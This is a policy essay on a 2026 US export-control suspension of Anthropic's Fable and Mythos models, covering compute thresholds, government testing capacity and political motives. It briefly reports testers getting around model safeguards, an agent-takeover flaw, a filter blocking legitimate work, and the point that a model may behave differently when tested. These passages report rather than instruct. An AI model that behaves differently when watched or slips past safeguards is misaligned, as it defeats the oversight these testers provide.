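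An administration official answered that other models were not a threat because they didn't reach the standard Mythos had set. This makes sense if officials feared what someone might extract next as well as what Amazon had already extracted, since a small gap in a very capable model's safeguards can matter more than a large one in a weak model's. But Anthropic says that nobody had found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities broadly, and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion accurately, the government's own experts thought well of safeguards whose weakness the government had treated as an emergency.

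Government testers had also helped Anthropic probe those safeguards for weeks before the launch. So either the testers missed a serious weakness in the spring, or officials overreacted to a minor one in June.

A short suspension could have been sensible even if the weakness turned out to be minor. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials saw a 1 percent chance that the weakness would lead to $10 billion of damage, and that each day offline cost $10 million. Spending three days checking whether other models could do the same would cost $30 million and avoid $100 million of expected damage. If they could, another 15 days offline would cost $150 million and prevent very little. The first weekend is therefore much easier to defend than the two weeks after it. Officials could also have explained their reasons at any point without describing the technique.

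### What the interruption cost

Nobody seems to have added up the losses from the order. Forrester's *Total Recall* doubts that businesses suffered much, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and most hadn't yet built anything on it. The same order six months after a launch would have been far more disruptive. Defenders using Mythos to find flaws before criminals did probably lost the most, and the open letter complained that the order had taken the best models away from them.

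Some of the harm outlasted the suspension. The new filter still blocked legitimate work after Fable returned. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations at first, so allied countries waited longer. Fortune (2026) describes how European companies realised that a foreign government could, without warning or appeal, switch off software they depend on. Customers with that fear will pay less for American AI or keep a second supplier.

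The order could also make software less secure if developers respond by making their models refuse defensive security research. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that the order set a precedent against American models doing such research.

### An export law used as a safety law

This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export law is poorly suited to this purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to nationals of every foreign country. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United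 States counts as an export, but someone who uses Fable receives its answers, not the model. The department might reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June disputes that using a model over the internet is an export.

Export law was attractive because it let the department bind one company quickly, by private letter, without a hearing or published reasons. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute makes the process transparent and grounds it in technical facts. That position is reasonable, even though it is convenient for a company that has just lost such a dispute.

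The episode also shows that the government can stop a release without a federal safety law. The tool it used gave the public less information than a licensing law probably would. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the scheme. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". When Fable returned, OpenAI was still holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to officials every day. Opponents of regulation therefore need to compare a new law with this arrangement rather than with a free market.

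### Computing power and revenue as stand-ins for danger

Officials can't examine every model closely, so legislators look for an easy way to identify the ones that matter. Most have chosen the number of computing operations used in training. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, because a much smaller specialised model might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. California still uses a threshold of 10^26, and the EU uses 10^25.

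For an ordinary language model, the number of operations is roughly

$$6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that it uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text it trains on. Two models from 2024, with figures published by their developers, show how the measure can go wrong:

| Model | Parameters in use | Pieces of text | Operations | Above the EU threshold? |
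|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

DeepSeek's model needed less than a tenth of the computation that Meta's did, yet beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The EU threshold would cover Meta's model but not DeepSeek's, and California's would cover neither. The European Commission can extend the stricter duties to a model below the EU threshold, but only after someone there notices that it is unusually capable.

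Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, in a little over two years a developer could use 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models. Cheaper chips also let developers train more unremarkable models above the threshold, so both kinds of error grow unless legislators keep revising it.

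Any threshold based on computing power treats Fable and Mythos identically, because both come from one training run. Yet the Commerce Department cleared Mythos for selected users four days before it cleared Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. The department evidently considered who would use the model and what protections were around it, which a computing threshold doesn't measure.

Revenue thresholds serve a different purpose, which is to spare small companies paperwork they can't easily afford. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a developer may build powerful AI before it sells anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product. A rule that applied only above $500 million of revenue would not have covered it. Anthropic's draft bill partly solves this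 by also counting what a company spends on AI research.

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds based on computation would probably fail to reduce risk. Lennart Heim and Koessler's co-written defense of them appeared the same year, but it supported them only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. On the evidence so far, this narrower use is defensible. If the filter wrongly flags a model, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, which is a small burden if the closer examination is sound.

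### Who does the closer look

In the United States, the job of judging frontier models belongs to CAISI, which recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every five hours, on average.

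The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent institute has stood in since. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a legal basis and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). OpenAI has also asked for the centre to get more money, which suggests the company expects some benefit from it.

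Kessler's bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would cover every kind of controlled export, not just AI. Still, the government had put far more money into the agency that can switch a model off than into the agency that can assess whether a model should be switched off.

Pay makes it hard for the UK and US governments to compete with AI companies for researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised research jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000. Anthropic was advertising research jobs at $300,000 or more, plus shares that have since become very valuable. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding and industrial policy instead of testing models.

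The EU has stronger legal rights than Britain or the United States. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. British and American testers depend mostly on developers' consent, although the Fable order gave American developers a strong reason to consent.

Small government teams have found weaknesses that developers missed. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take control of its ChatGPT Agent by combining flaws that OpenAI's engineers had thought harmless. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That year British testers also found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its own safeguards after American and British testers got around them. These cases show that outside testers with good access can catch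 real faults with little work, since a few weeks of testing by a small team led to repairs in products with a huge number of users. But the accounts come from the developers, who decide which discoveries to publicise, so they can't show how much the testers overlooked.

The Fable case reflects less well on governments. British and American officials had taken part in thousands of hours of testing, yet Amazon reported its technique within two days of the launch. Luck may explain some of the difference, and a public release always draws far more people looking for faults than any agency can hire.

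### What a good test still gets wrong

A model may behave differently when it is being tested than when people use it, so a reassuring result doesn't prove that it is safe. Even a fairly accurate test will flag more safe models than dangerous ones if dangerous ones are rare enough. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average it flags 2.7 models a year, and 1.9 of those are safe.

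A regulator with that record would look incompetent, because about seven in ten of its interventions would be mistakes, but it could still be worth having. If, to use invented figures again, each false alarm costs $200 million and each dangerous model it misses does $10 billion of damage, the test prevents $8 billion of harm a year and causes $380 million. So even if the Fable suspension was a false alarm, that wouldn't show that officials should have no power to suspend a model. They should, however, limit the cost of false alarms by checking quickly and ending the suspension as soon as the evidence allows.

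Officials also test for the dangers they have in mind. In June they were worried about what customers might do with Fable. The break-ins that came to light in July happened while developers were testing their own agents, so barring foreign customers would not have prevented them.

### When the government has other aims

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Defense Department because the company wouldn't let the military use its models in autonomous weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. The Trump administration responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk (Defense One, 2026). In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation (Fortune, 2026), and the two sides were still in court.

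The department had a serious argument that an elected government, not a software supplier, should decide which lawful operations its armed forces carry out. But it could have acted on that principle by buying from another supplier. Congress wrote the supply chain law to counter sabotage and spying, and a company that openly refuses certain uses is doing neither. Unless the government had other evidence, it appears to have used a security power to win a contract dispute, and in doing so it pushed a developer to remove limits on its models. Tabarrok had predicted in 2024 that governments would favour military uses of AI over safety.

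On balance, haste and distrust explain the June order better than revenge does. Some evidence does suggest that the order was part of the same quarrel. President Trump had called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", the order named no other developer, and the alleged danger existed in rivals' models. But officials looking for a pretext could have objected before the launch, and several companies raised the alarm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the officials who pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable, had helped to repair relations with the company. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that after the talks Trump said Amodei had responded "very responsibly". The government could make haste and distrust a more believable explanation by publishing its evidence.

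The Commerce Department also promotes American exports, which can conflict with safety. Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months for permission to sell one of the main chips involved. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of that chip. Still, the department was willing to let Chinese companies buy hardware for building their own models, and a month later it stopped a French hospital or a Canadian bank from asking Fable questions. The chip sales may have a commercial justification, but the two decisions are hard to reconcile with a single view of the danger.

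The testing centre now faces similar doubts. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had already stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, which it needs. Both could happen, and without published results outsiders could not tell whether the findings had changed.

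Who holds the power to stop a model therefore matters as much as whether that power exists. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June letter. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model. Had that rule applied in June, the judge would probably have asked why GPT-5.5 could stay online.
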